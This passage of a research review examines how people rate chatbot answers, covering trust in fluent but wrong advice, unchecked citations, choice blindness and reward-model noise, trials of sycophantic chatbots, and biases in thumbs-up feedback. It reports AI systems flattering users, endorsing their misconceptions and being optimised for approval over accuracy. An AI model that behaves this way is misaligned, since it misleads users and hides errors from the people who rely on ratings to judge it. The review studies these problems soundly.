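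These models are old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions that were hard for the models, so the error rates are far above those of ordinary use today. The effect of length probably depends less on the model than the error rates do. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences made the explanations more convincing, since people prefer long and detailed ones.

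### Medical advice

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 patient questions that registered doctors had already answered on the website HealthTap. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, with "maybe" as an option. The researchers classed 56 per cent of the AI answers as high accuracy and the rest as low accuracy. In the main experiment, 96 lay people each rated ten answers without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them.

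Participants judged 95 per cent of the high-accuracy AI answers to be valid, 87 per cent of the low-accuracy ones and 81 per cent of the doctors' answers. Their average trust ratings were 4.26, 4.06 and 3.85 out of 5, respectively. They also said they were about as likely to follow low-accuracy advice as high-accuracy advice.

Readability may partly explain the doctors' low scores. Participants found the AI answers easier to understand, whether accurate or not, and some of the doctors seem to have written in a hurry. One reply about taping an athlete's fingers has several typing errors.

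The 87 per cent figure probably overstates how readily people accept plainly wrong advice. Three "maybe" verdicts and one "yes" put an answer in the low-accuracy group, so the group included some answers that no physician had called wrong. The physicians also knew they were judging an AI's answers. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source scored AI answers below doctors' answers, while those who didn't know the source gave scores that did not differ significantly.

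Denecke and Gabarron (2026) got a much more encouraging result in *But it sounded confident*. They showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 chatbot replies about chest pain, rashes, headaches with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. On average, 75 per cent of participants agreed that an accurate reply was accurate, and 23 per cent agreed that an inaccurate reply was accurate. On a 7-point scale, participants trusted inaccurate replies about 2 points less than accurate ones.

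The errors in this study were often easier to spot. Only 11 per cent of participants called a reply accurate when it said heartburn is never dangerous and told the user to ignore it. More participants, 36 per cent, accepted a more plausible reply that put a headache with disturbed vision down to eye strain or dehydration. The results need some caution because the researchers decided which replies were accurate without asking a clinician. Everyone also saw the replies in the same order, so people may have become more suspicious as they went along.

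Tone mattered little here, which seems to contradict Steyvers and colleagues. But the tentative replies used mild words such as "probably", whereas Steyvers and colleagues had the model say openly that it wasn't sure. The participants' opinion of the advice may also have affected how confident they thought it sounded. They rated all five inaccurate replies as sounding less confident (3.9 to 4.3 out of 7) than any of the accurate ones (4.8 to 5.8), whichever tone the text was meant to have.

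### Programming answers in 2023

Programmers can often test an answer by running it, so they should be good at catching errors. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) examined this when ChatGPT was new. The researchers gave ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, and compared its answers with the human answers there and with official documentation. They found errors in 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and unnecessary material in 77 per cent.

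Twelve people with programming experience, mostly students, judged 56 pairs of answers, each with one from ChatGPT and one from a person. Although they could search the web and run the code, they failed to recognise wrong answers 39 per cent of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35 per cent of the pairs, and 77 per cent of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong.

The 77 per cent figure sounds worse than it is. The researchers picked eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly, so if participants had chosen at random, about 62 per cent of the ChatGPT answers they chose would have been wrong. With so few people and questions, the difference between 62 and 77 per cent means little. Overall, the participants did notice quality. They rated the human answers 4.41 out of 5 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.21, and they usually preferred the human ones.

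The interviews reveal more about why participants missed errors. Seven of the twelve said ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations had made them believe a wrong answer, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. Participants tended to miss errors when checking meant setting up the code in a development environment or reading long documentation.

Running code also reveals some errors much more easily than others. Only 2 per cent of the code errors in ChatGPT's answers were syntax errors, which usually stop a program from running. Another 48 per cent were logic errors, which may let the program run but return the wrong result. A user will notice a wrong result only if they know what it should be.

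### Citations that few people open

AI search tools cite web pages so that readers can check the answers. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) audited four early tools on 1,450 queries each. Annotators found that the cited pages fully supported only 51.5 per cent of the sentences in the answers, and that 74.5 per cent of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

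The annotators also rated how helpful and informative each answer seemed. These ratings had a correlation of −0.96 with the accuracy of the citations, so more accurate citations went with lower ratings. A correlation this strong presumably comes from comparing the averages of the four tools, and four points are too few to establish a general rule. Liu and colleagues suggest that some tools copied closely from the pages they cited, which makes sentences match their source but often not fit the question.

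Newer audits still find unsupported claims, but they count them in different ways, so together they can't show a trend. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of 40 to 80 per cent in deep-research tools, which write long reports from many searches. In the worst case, 97.5 per cent of the relevant statements from Perplexity's tool had no support in its own sources. In a 2026 audit, Xu and colleagues classed about 11 per cent of 98,020 claims as insufficiently supported, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field.

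Readers give answers credit for having citations, often without looking at them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a randomised experiment with 4,927 American adults and answers from Google's AI search. Adding reference links raised trust in the answers just as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. *Search Arena* (2025) similarly found that irrelevant citations helped an answer in public votes almost as much as supporting ones.

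In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary use by letting 303 people each ask ten questions of their own. Some saw answers without citations, and others saw answers with one or five. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one. Some participants got random citations, taken from other people's questions, and trusted the answers less than participants who got relevant citations. Li and Aral found no such difference with invented links, perhaps because an invented link on the right subject is harder to spot than a link on an unrelated one.

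Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment only had to move the mouse over a citation's number to see the web address, but they checked citations on only 9.8 per cent of the answers that had them. They had less trust in the answers they checked, though this may be because they checked the ones they already doubted.

Li and Aral also showed some people a randomly made-up percentage of users who had supposedly found an answer helpful. High percentages raised trust and low ones reduced it. If a product shows its ratings to users, later ratings therefore depend on earlier ones, and averaging them removes less of the error.

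### The cost of checking

To check the labetalol dose, a user has to find a reliable source, understand it and compare the numbers, but they can see in a few seconds that the answer is fluent, detailed and neatly laid out. When checking seems to take more effort than it is worth, people judge the answer by these visible features.

A simple model shows what this does to approval. Suppose users effectively check a share v of answers, either because they know the facts or because they look them up, and judge all of those correctly. They judge the rest by appearance and approve a share a of them, right or wrong. Then

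approval of right answers = v + (1 − v)·a

approval of wrong answers = (1 − v)·a

and the gap between the two is exactly v. By this measure, the lay people in Shekar and colleagues' experiment effectively checked 8 per cent of the AI answers, and those in Denecke and Gabarron's about 53 per cent. The model assumes that wrong answers look as good as right ones. If wrong answers look worse, as the dismissive advice about heartburn did, the gap overstates how much people checked.

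In the model, making answers more attractive raises a, which increases approval of both right and wrong answers. Nearly all of the increase comes from answers nobody checked. If v is 8 per cent and a rises from 80 to 90 per cent, approval of wrong answers rises from 74 to 83 per cent with no change in accuracy.

People tend to overestimate how well they check chatbot answers. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American AI users. About 95 per cent were at least somewhat confident they could judge the accuracy of chatbot answers. A similar share said they verified answers at least some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did.

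### When people notice errors

People notice errors when they use an answer and it doesn't work, such as when code crashes, a recipe fails, or a link leads nowhere. The snake-plant experiment imitated this by showing people the correct answer. If the chatbot had been wrong, their overall impression of it then fell by 1.8 points out of 5. A rating left after trying out an answer should therefore be a much better guide to correctness than one left straight after reading it.

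Knowledge of the field also helps, but feeling knowledgeable may not. The physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study had doubts about 44 per cent of GPT-3's answers, and lay people accepted most of those answers as valid. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, people who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50 per cent were not detectably better than the others at judging GPT-3.5's answers, with an AUC of 0.60 against 0.58. The programmers' familiarity with a topic made no significant difference either. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), feeling familiar with a topic and trusting the chatbot were both associated with lower accuracy when the chatbot's initial answer was wrong, while scepticism and digital literacy were associated with higher accuracy. A company therefore can't identify expert raters simply by asking users how much they know.

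High stakes make people more cautious, but not necessarily better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Warren and colleagues' participants rated medical answers as less accurate than the others, whether the answers were right or wrong, so their caution didn't help them work out which dose was correct.

### Choice blindness

People may hold preferences between two answers very loosely, so votes that compare answers aren't necessarily more reliable than single ratings. In an experiment on choice blindness, people chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, and researchers secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

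In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers and pick the better answer in each pair. They then had to justify some of their choices on a new page that showed only the answer they had picked, except that for four pairs per person it showed the rejected answer instead. Participants failed to report the swap in 91 per cent of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never reported one. One person had chosen a good explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When they were shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

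The true rate of blindness is probably lower than 91 per cent, because some participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and 40 per cent showed some awareness of the manipulation, although many of them hadn't objected at the time. The experiment swapped answers after people had chosen, whereas an ordinary voting site records the original click, so a missed swap doesn't make that click wrong. But the missed swaps suggest that many people had no firm reason for their choice, and that a slightly different presentation might have changed it.

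Wu tested separately how much unreliable choices would harm a reward model. Wu took 160,800 existing comparisons by annotators and randomly switched the winner and loser in up to half of them. None of these errors came from the choice-blindness participants. Wu then measured how often the reward model picked the right winner and how large the gap was between the two scores.

The gap shrank much faster than the accuracy. It halved when 16 per cent of the labels were wrong for a small model and 33 per cent for a larger one. But with 10 per cent wrong, the small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The Bradley-Terry formula explains why. If a share s of votes is switched at random, an answer that should win with probability p appears to win with probability

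p′ = s + (1 − 2s)·p

For p = 0.9 and s = 0.3, p′ is 0.66. The better answer still wins, so an accuracy test that counts only winners does not detect a problem. But the score gap that the reward model learns, log(p′ / (1 − p′)), falls from 2.2 to 0.66.

Errors in the pairs with the closest scores did much more damage than random errors. When Wu switched the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps in score, where people are most likely to be unsure, the signal almost disappeared. Switching the 30 per cent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact.

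Wu then used the damaged reward models for best-of-N sampling, with up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the selected answers with an undamaged reward model. With half the labels switched, picking the highest-scoring answer was no better than picking one at random, as expected from labels that contain no information. But the damaged model's own scores kept rising as N grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

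### From experiments to spontaneous thumbs

None of these experiments observed people choosing whether to leave a thumbs-up, and the differences could make participants either better or worse than real users at judging answers. Most participants had to say whether an answer was accurate, valid or trustworthy, which directs their attention to errors in a way that a thumbs-up button doesn't. But most were also judging answers to somebody else's question, whereas real users know what they needed, can ask a follow-up question and may try the advice before rating it.

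The experiments also collected a judgement from every participant, whereas only a few users of a real product rate its answers. Those users' ratings may be more reliable than these results suggest if they are the ones who checked the answers, or less reliable if they are the ones who were delighted by a persuasive answer.

Wrong answers were far more common in most of these experiments than they should be in a good chatbot today. When wrong answers are rarer, a thumbs-down is weaker evidence that an answer is wrong. Shekar and colleagues' participants rejected 5 per cent of the high-accuracy AI answers and 13 per cent of the low-accuracy ones. If users rejected answers at the same rates with a chatbot that gave low-accuracy answers only 5 per cent of the time, about seven out of every eight rejections would be of high-accuracy answers, because there would be so many more of them.

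## Experiments with agreeable and disagreeing chatbots

People can like a chatbot that doesn't help them. Researchers test how often this happens by randomly assigning people to an agreeable chatbot or one that challenges them, then measuring what they think of the chatbot and how it affects them.

Some of these trials used people's own problems. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 800 Americans talked to a chatbot about a past conflict, and the chatbot either defended or condemned what they had done. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), an article in Korean, describes a similar trial that Hall and Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, in which 438 people discussed their relationship problems. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner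 and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people.

Other trials gave people tasks. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) asked 24 students to fix faulty machine-learning programs, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) asked 1,500 people to make economic decisions.

| Trial | Agreeable chatbot compared with | What people thought of the agreeable one | What happened to its users |
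|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | One that condemned the user | Higher quality (+0.46 on a 7-point scale), more trust, more wish to return | Surer they had been right (+1.03), less willing to make amends (−0.49) |
| Hall and Hart, according to Lee | One that challenged the user | More likeable and enjoyable, more wish to return | Felt they had learned less, wrote shorter replies |
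| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | A neutral one | More helpful and understanding | Slightly less satisfied with their social interactions |
| Bo and colleagues | One that corrected mistakes | About the same | Fixed the programs less well, corrected fewer false beliefs |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary one | Less useful, less enjoyable | Stayed closer to their first inclination |

The agreeable chatbot got better ratings in three trials, similar ratings in one and worse ratings in one. Much of the difference between these results comes from what the researchers compared the agreeable chatbot with.

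### How often chatbots side with the user

Before their trials, Cheng and colleagues tested how often 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, approve of what a user has done or plans to do. They report that the models did so "49% more often than humans", but the figure is in percentage points. An appendix to the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the rates for 3,027 requests for advice. People approved in 39.1 per cent of cases and the models in 77 to 94 per cent, with an average of about 87, which is 48 points higher. The models therefore approved more than twice as often as people, whereas a 49 per cent increase would have put their rate at only about 58 per cent. The Decoder also gives the gaps in percentage points, from 38 to 55 depending on the model.

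According to Stanford (2026), the 49-point gap is an average that includes posts from a Reddit forum where strangers judge whether the poster behaved badly. The gap for those posts was 51 points, partly because the researchers kept only posts whose top verdict was that the poster was in the wrong, which set the human approval rate at zero. In one post, someone had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park that had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

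The approval rates also leave out most answers, because Cheng and colleagues counted only those that explicitly approved or disapproved. This excluded between 57 and 86 per cent of each model's answers to the advice requests. As a share of all answers, explicit approval was 39 per cent for GPT-5, 12 per cent for people and 11 per cent for Mistral-7B. Most models still side with users more than people do, but the size of the difference depends heavily on how neutral answers are counted.

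### Conflicts with friends and family

In the live trial, participants recalled a conflict similar to one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling off the guest list for a party. They discussed the conflict with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages, then filled in a survey.

The agreeable chatbot's quality ratings were modestly higher, by about a third of a standard deviation judging from the confidence intervals. The chatbot that condemned people still scored about 5 out of 7. A randomly chosen user of the agreeable chatbot would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the other about 59 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The effect on how right people thought they had been was nearly twice as large, about 0.6 standard deviations.

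Another 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four Reddit dilemmas, read a single reply, and then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Of those whose reply had sided with them, 50 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others. The recipients were imaginary, but the messages show a change in what participants wrote as well as in their survey answers.

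The trial can't show which chatbot caused the difference. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The trial had no comparison group that used a neutral chatbot, or one that used no chatbot. Agreement may have made people less willing to apologise, or condemnation may have made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

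Ibrahim and colleagues did have a neutral chatbot, made by using a second model to strip approving language from the replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with an agreeable chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more than a conversation with the neutral one did. It also didn't make them worse at taking the other person's perspective. This doesn't directly contradict Cheng and colleagues, because blaming someone else isn't the same as refusing to apologise, but it suggests that part of the effect they found came from the chatbot that condemned people.

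Ratings can also change when the answer doesn't. In one of the experiments with imagined dilemmas, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the same replies 0.64 points higher for quality when they thought a person had written them. In the same experiment, siding with the user added 0.90 points. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their view of the dispute just as much.

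### Students fixing faulty programs

A personal conflict rarely has a correct answer, so it is hard to tell whether a high rating for the agreeable chatbot was a mistake. Bo and colleagues avoided this problem by planting four errors in each of two machine-learning programs. In one program, for instance, the training data contained ten times as many examples of one category as of the other. Each student worked on one program with an agreeable chatbot and on the other with a corrective one.

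A hidden model with access to the solutions read the student's messages and listed any misconceptions in them. The agreeable chatbot then endorsed the misconceptions, while the corrective one corrected them. The researchers wanted both chatbots to behave alike when the student had no misconceptions, so this is a much cleaner comparison than one between approval and condemnation.

Students improved their programs more and gave up more of their false beliefs with the corrective chatbot than with the agreeable one. Unhelpful over-reliance, such as following wrong or irrelevant advice, occurred in 47.4 per cent of interactions with the agreeable chatbot and 3 per cent of those with the corrective one. Yet the students rated the two about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, and 71 per cent noticed no difference between them.

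The students could see how well their program performed, which should have helped them judge the advice. But each chatbot came with a different program, so a student who did badly could easily have concluded that the program was harder. Users of real chatbots also seldom find out how the same task would have gone with a better answer. With only 24 students, the researchers could have missed a modest difference in ratings, but not one as large as the gap in over-reliance.

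Nobody preferred the agreeable chatbot, but the result is still evidence against relying on user ratings. A company that compared the two chatbots by ratings would have had no reason to choose the one that helped its users.

### True examples that mislead

An agreeable chatbot can mislead someone without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed this with a version of a classic puzzle. They told 557 people that a hidden rule governed the sequence 2-4-6. Participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot then showed them another sequence that followed the rule, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all.

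The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people who see 2-4-6 guess a narrower rule, such as "even numbers that go up by 2". If the chatbot responds with 8-10-12, its example fits the real rule but also fits the guess, so the guess seems more likely to be right.

A little probability shows why it shouldn't. Suppose a participant is weighing the narrow rule against the real one, and the numbers go no higher than 100. Then 48 sequences fit the narrow rule, from 2-4-6 to 96-98-100. The real rule allows 50 choices for each of the three numbers, or 125,000 sequences. If the chatbot picked at random from the sequences that fit the rule, it would show 8-10-12 with probability 1/48 under the narrow rule and 1/125,000 under the real one. By Bayes' rule, the participant should then update like this:

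new odds = old odds × (1/48) ÷ (1/125,000) ≈ old odds × 2,604

Even a participant who at first thought the real rule was 100 times more likely than the narrow one would now consider the narrow one 26 times more likely.

But the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because it fits the participant's guess, and it would have done that whichever rule was true. The probability of seeing that sequence is therefore 1/48 under either rule, so the odds should not change. The participant's arithmetic is correct, but it treats a selected example as a random one. A sequence drawn at random from the real rule, such as 14-6-38, would have ruled out the narrow rule.

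Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Write d₀ for the first sequence, d₁ for the one the chatbot adds and h for any possible rule. If people choose their guesses in proportion to how likely they think each rule is, and the chatbot picks examples to fit those guesses, then

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

The example does not change people's average belief in each rule. A large group of users gets no closer to the truth, even though each user keeps seeing examples that fit their own guess and grows surer of it.

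The experiment tested different ways of choosing the examples.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The difference between sequences that fit the guess and sequences that contradicted it (8.4 and 14.1 per cent of people found the rule) could be due to chance, but the gap between ordinary GPT-5.1 and random sequences is too large for that. Another group talked to a chatbot that praised their thinking but had no instructions about which sequences to choose. Of that group, 11.8 per cent found the rule, so praise did no obvious harm beyond that of the ordinary chatbot, and the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the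 tone.

Batista and Griffiths measured people's confidence rather than their ratings of the chatbot, but the dropout rates are suggestive. Among those who saw random sequences, 16.1 per cent never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. A company that treated staying in the conversation as a sign of satisfaction would have preferred the confirming chatbot. The dropouts also make the 29.5 per cent figure a little uncertain, since people who were stuck may have been the most likely to leave.

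### Slanted advice can still inform

The puzzle is an extreme case, because a user who sees only fitting examples learns nothing new. Most answers from real chatbots contain some information the user didn't expect. Conlon and Schwardmann found that this new information can outweigh the slant.

Each participant faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest some money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Depending on their group, they then decided on their own, talked to an ordinary chatbot or talked to one with instructions to be more sycophantic. For each decision, the researchers calculated

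divergence = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down

If a chatbot pushes people further towards what they already favour, divergence goes up.

The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. But divergence fell by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chatbot, and people's accuracy on tasks with correct answers improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann had asked for predictions, 82.3 per cent had expected divergence to rise.

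This trial is the best evidence here that an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot can leave people better off than no chatbot. Few of the trials could have shown this, because few included a group without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. In support of this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users did. However, the decisions were mostly about money and forecasts, and people may discount flattery less readily when asking whether they treated a friend badly.

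The more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user. Divergence was higher with this version than with the ordinary chatbot, but not detectably different from divergence with no chatbot. The extra agreement therefore cancelled much of the ordinary chatbot's benefit, but did not make people detectably more extreme than they would have been on their own.

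### When people reject flattery

Participants also rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary chatbot, and were somewhat less willing to use it again in a later decision. That last measure had real consequences for them, so it is more convincing than an ordinary survey answer. A company following these user ratings would have avoided the extra sycophancy.

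Compliments may alert people to a chatbot's sycophancy. In an experiment by Sun and Wang, people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* reports that people grew sceptical when a chatbot both shifted its opinion towards theirs and complimented them. Without the compliments, they noticed the shifting opinions much less and often found the chatbot more authentic. People seem to dislike flattery when they notice it, so a company could improve its chatbot's ratings by removing the compliments, even if the chatbot still agreed with everyone.

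People may even mistake agreement for fairness. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments in which participants saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues' participants described their conversations in their own words. About the same share called the chatbot objective when it had defended them (7 per cent) as when it had condemned them (8 per cent).

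A dislike of obvious flattery changes the earlier formula for leading questions, in which each bit of extra agreement added the same amount to the rating. As before, s is the chatbot's readiness to go along with a false belief of strength x, which costs α in quality and gains β in approval. Adding a penalty γ that grows quickly as the agreement becomes obvious gives, on average,

rating = q₀ + (β − α)·s·x − γ·s²

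If β is larger than α, this is highest at

s = (β − α)·x / (2γ)

Quality is highest at s = 0, where the chatbot doesn't go along with the false belief at all. The penalty therefore limits how sycophantic the best-rated chatbot can be, but that chatbot is still more sycophantic than the most accurate one.

This would explain why participants rated agreement higher than condemnation in Cheng and colleagues' trial, but rated extra agreement lower than the ordinary amount in Conlon and Schwardmann's. The formula isn't fitted to data from either trial, and the trials covered very different topics. But Conlon and Schwardmann similarly conclude that existing chatbots may already be about as agreeable as users want.

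### What people like about an agreeable chatbot

Asking people to rate specific qualities helps explain why they prefer one chatbot to another. Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 people discuss a personal situation with an agreeable or a neutral chatbot, then rate different kinds of support. The agreeable chatbot scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for making people feel validated. For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was only 0.07 and could easily be due to chance.

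In another of their experiments, 500 people had short conversations with an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent picked the agreeable one, compared with 33.3 per cent expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to praise its objectivity.

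Hall and Hart's participants also seem to have valued being challenged, in a way. According to Lee, those who talked to the challenging chatbot enjoyed it less but felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed replies. The longer replies may show deeper thought, as Hall and Hart believe, or people may just have been defending themselves. The ordinary and agreeable chatbots had similar effects on enjoyment and on how deeply people engaged with the problem.

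Two companies could therefore rank the same chatbots in opposite orders if one asked users "Did you enjoy this?" and the other asked "Did you learn something?" A thumbs-up button doesn't specify which question the user is answering. Enjoyment still has some value. Someone who writes to a chatbot after a break-up may mainly want to feel understood, and an answer that achieves this meets part of their need.

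### When the user is right

Agreement is the correct response when the user is right, but most of these trials didn't test whether the user was right. Cheng and colleagues chose ambiguous conflicts for the live chats, and each of their two chatbots took a fixed side regardless of what the participant had done.

If 70 per cent of the participants in the live chats had behaved reasonably, a chatbot that always defends the user would give the right verdict in 70 per cent of conversations, and one that always condemns the user would do so in 30 per cent. The agreeable chatbot would then deserve the better rating. Nobody knows what the actual share was. The imagined dilemmas are stronger evidence that ratings can favour the wrong verdict, because Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all four, and participants still gave higher ratings to the replies that took the poster's side.

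Creative work is another exception. Batista and Griffiths point out that following the user's existing idea is often right in such work. For example, a novelist who asks for more scenes in the same style doesn't need a random sample of all possible scenes.

### How far the trials resemble ordinary use

Most participants had only one short session, but a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that the preference for agreement lasts. Participants in the trial had 12 conversations about questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Those with the agreeable chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one did, and felt increasingly understood over the three weeks.

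The harm in that trial was small. Participants who used the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. The first group did not spend less time with other people, and the researchers found no effect on their intellectual humility. Larger effects may take more than three weeks to appear, or they may not exist.

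Some of the chatbots were also more extreme than real products. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, while their more sycophantic version was far above average. Cheng and colleagues' agreeable chatbot was more typical, as it approved of users' actions about as often as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did in the same conversations. The condemning chatbot was unrealistic, and few companies would consider releasing it. Bo and colleagues' corrective chatbot had help from a model that knew the solutions, which real chatbots usually lack.

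All the ratings came from paid surveys, whereas a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a spontaneous yes or no. A rough conversion is to count a rating of 5 or more out of 7 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. If ratings were roughly bell-shaped, the agreeable chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live chats would then get about 77 per cent thumbs-up, and the one that condemned people about 67 per cent. In practice, users who felt condemned might close the app without rating, which would hide some of the difference, or leave an angry thumbs-down, which would increase it.

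## Ratings left by users of chatbots and public voting sites

Most users of a real chatbot never rate its answers, whereas participants in an experiment have to. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use. The 372 developers in the sample sent it about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6 per cent. Nam and colleagues blame the low rate on a lack of motivation, since developers have to interrupt their work to leave a rating.

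If those 200 replies were a random sample, they would be enough to estimate the approval rate to within about 7 percentage points, which is good enough for many purposes. But the developers chose which replies to rate, and a larger sample chosen the same way wouldn't correct the resulting bias.

### Who rates, and when

People who give feedback tend to be heavy users. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey about chatbots, 81.4 per cent of the 129 people who finished used chatbots daily, compared with 28.7 per cent of the 108 who stopped partway. The difference between people who rate answers and people who don't is probably smaller, because clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes far less effort than finishing a long survey. The two survey groups were about equally satisfied with ChatGPT, but only 20 of the people who stopped early had rated it, too few to rule out a real difference.

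Anthropic expects its thumbs data to over-represent conversations that were notably helpful or notably bad, because people are more likely to flag those. The balance of positive and negative ratings seems to vary with the kind of feedback. In the Google developers' follow-up messages, negative remarks were about seven times as common as positive ones, perhaps because a user has to complain to get a better answer but gains nothing by saying thanks. By contrast, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 563,612 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude, and 79.8 per cent of the ratings were thumbs-up.

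Approval rates can be distorted when satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings at different rates. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations in a month, and 8,000 of them leave the user satisfied. If 1 per cent of satisfied users leave a thumbs-up and 4 per cent of dissatisfied users leave a thumbs-down, the company receives 80 of each, an approval rate of 50 per cent. The next month, the company adds a cheerful "Did this help?" prompt that doubles the rate at which satisfied users respond. Answer quality and user satisfaction stay the same, but there are now 160 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, and approval rises to 67 per cent.

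In general, if g is the share of satisfied users, and r₊ and r₋ are the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings, then

approval = g·r₊ / (g·r₊ + (1 − g)·r₋)

The company can't work out g from its log, because the log contains only two numbers, the thumbs-up and the thumbs-down per conversation, and these depend on three unknowns. The first month's log would be the same if only half of the users were satisfied and everyone rated 1.6 per cent of their conversations.

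The same uncertainty applies to Claude's 79.8 per cent. The share of satisfied users would be about 57 per cent if they were three times as likely to rate as dissatisfied users, and about 92 per cent if they were a third as likely.

### The mix of raters changes over time

A company can trust a rise or fall in approval only if these distortions stay constant. Claude's approval rate rose from 72.8 per cent in December 2024 to 83.7 per cent in October 2025. Anthropic released better models during that time, which may well explain some of the rise, but the subjects of the rated conversations also changed. The share about software development fell, while several more personal subjects became more common.

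A chatbot's approval rate can rise when the mix of subjects changes, even if its answers get no better. If users approve of 70 per cent of coding answers and 90 per cent of personal advice, the overall rate is 74 per cent when four-fifths of the answers are about coding and the rest are personal advice. It rises to 80 per cent when the split is even.

Better models can increase a topic's share of ratings even if the number of ratings about it stays the same. Suppose that, out of 1,000 ratings, 400 report basic failures such as broken code and 100 concern personal advice. If a new model eliminates 300 of the failures, 700 ratings remain, and the share about personal advice rises from 10 to about 14 per cent. Sharma and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for why potentially harmful conversations made up a growing share of Claude's ratings over the year.

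### Can a company correct for the missing ratings?

Survey researchers have long dealt with unrepresentative samples by dividing people into groups and giving each group its proper weight. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, apply this to chatbots. Their method, developed at Cisco, sorts conversations by topic, estimates the approval rate within each, and then computes

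overall quality = Σ (share of all conversations on the topic × approval within the topic)

Weighting ratings by each topic's share of conversations corrects for differences between topics. A topic with a tenth of the conversations but half of the complaints then counts for a tenth of the overall score. The weighting doesn't help if, within a topic, unhappy users are more likely to rate than happy ones.

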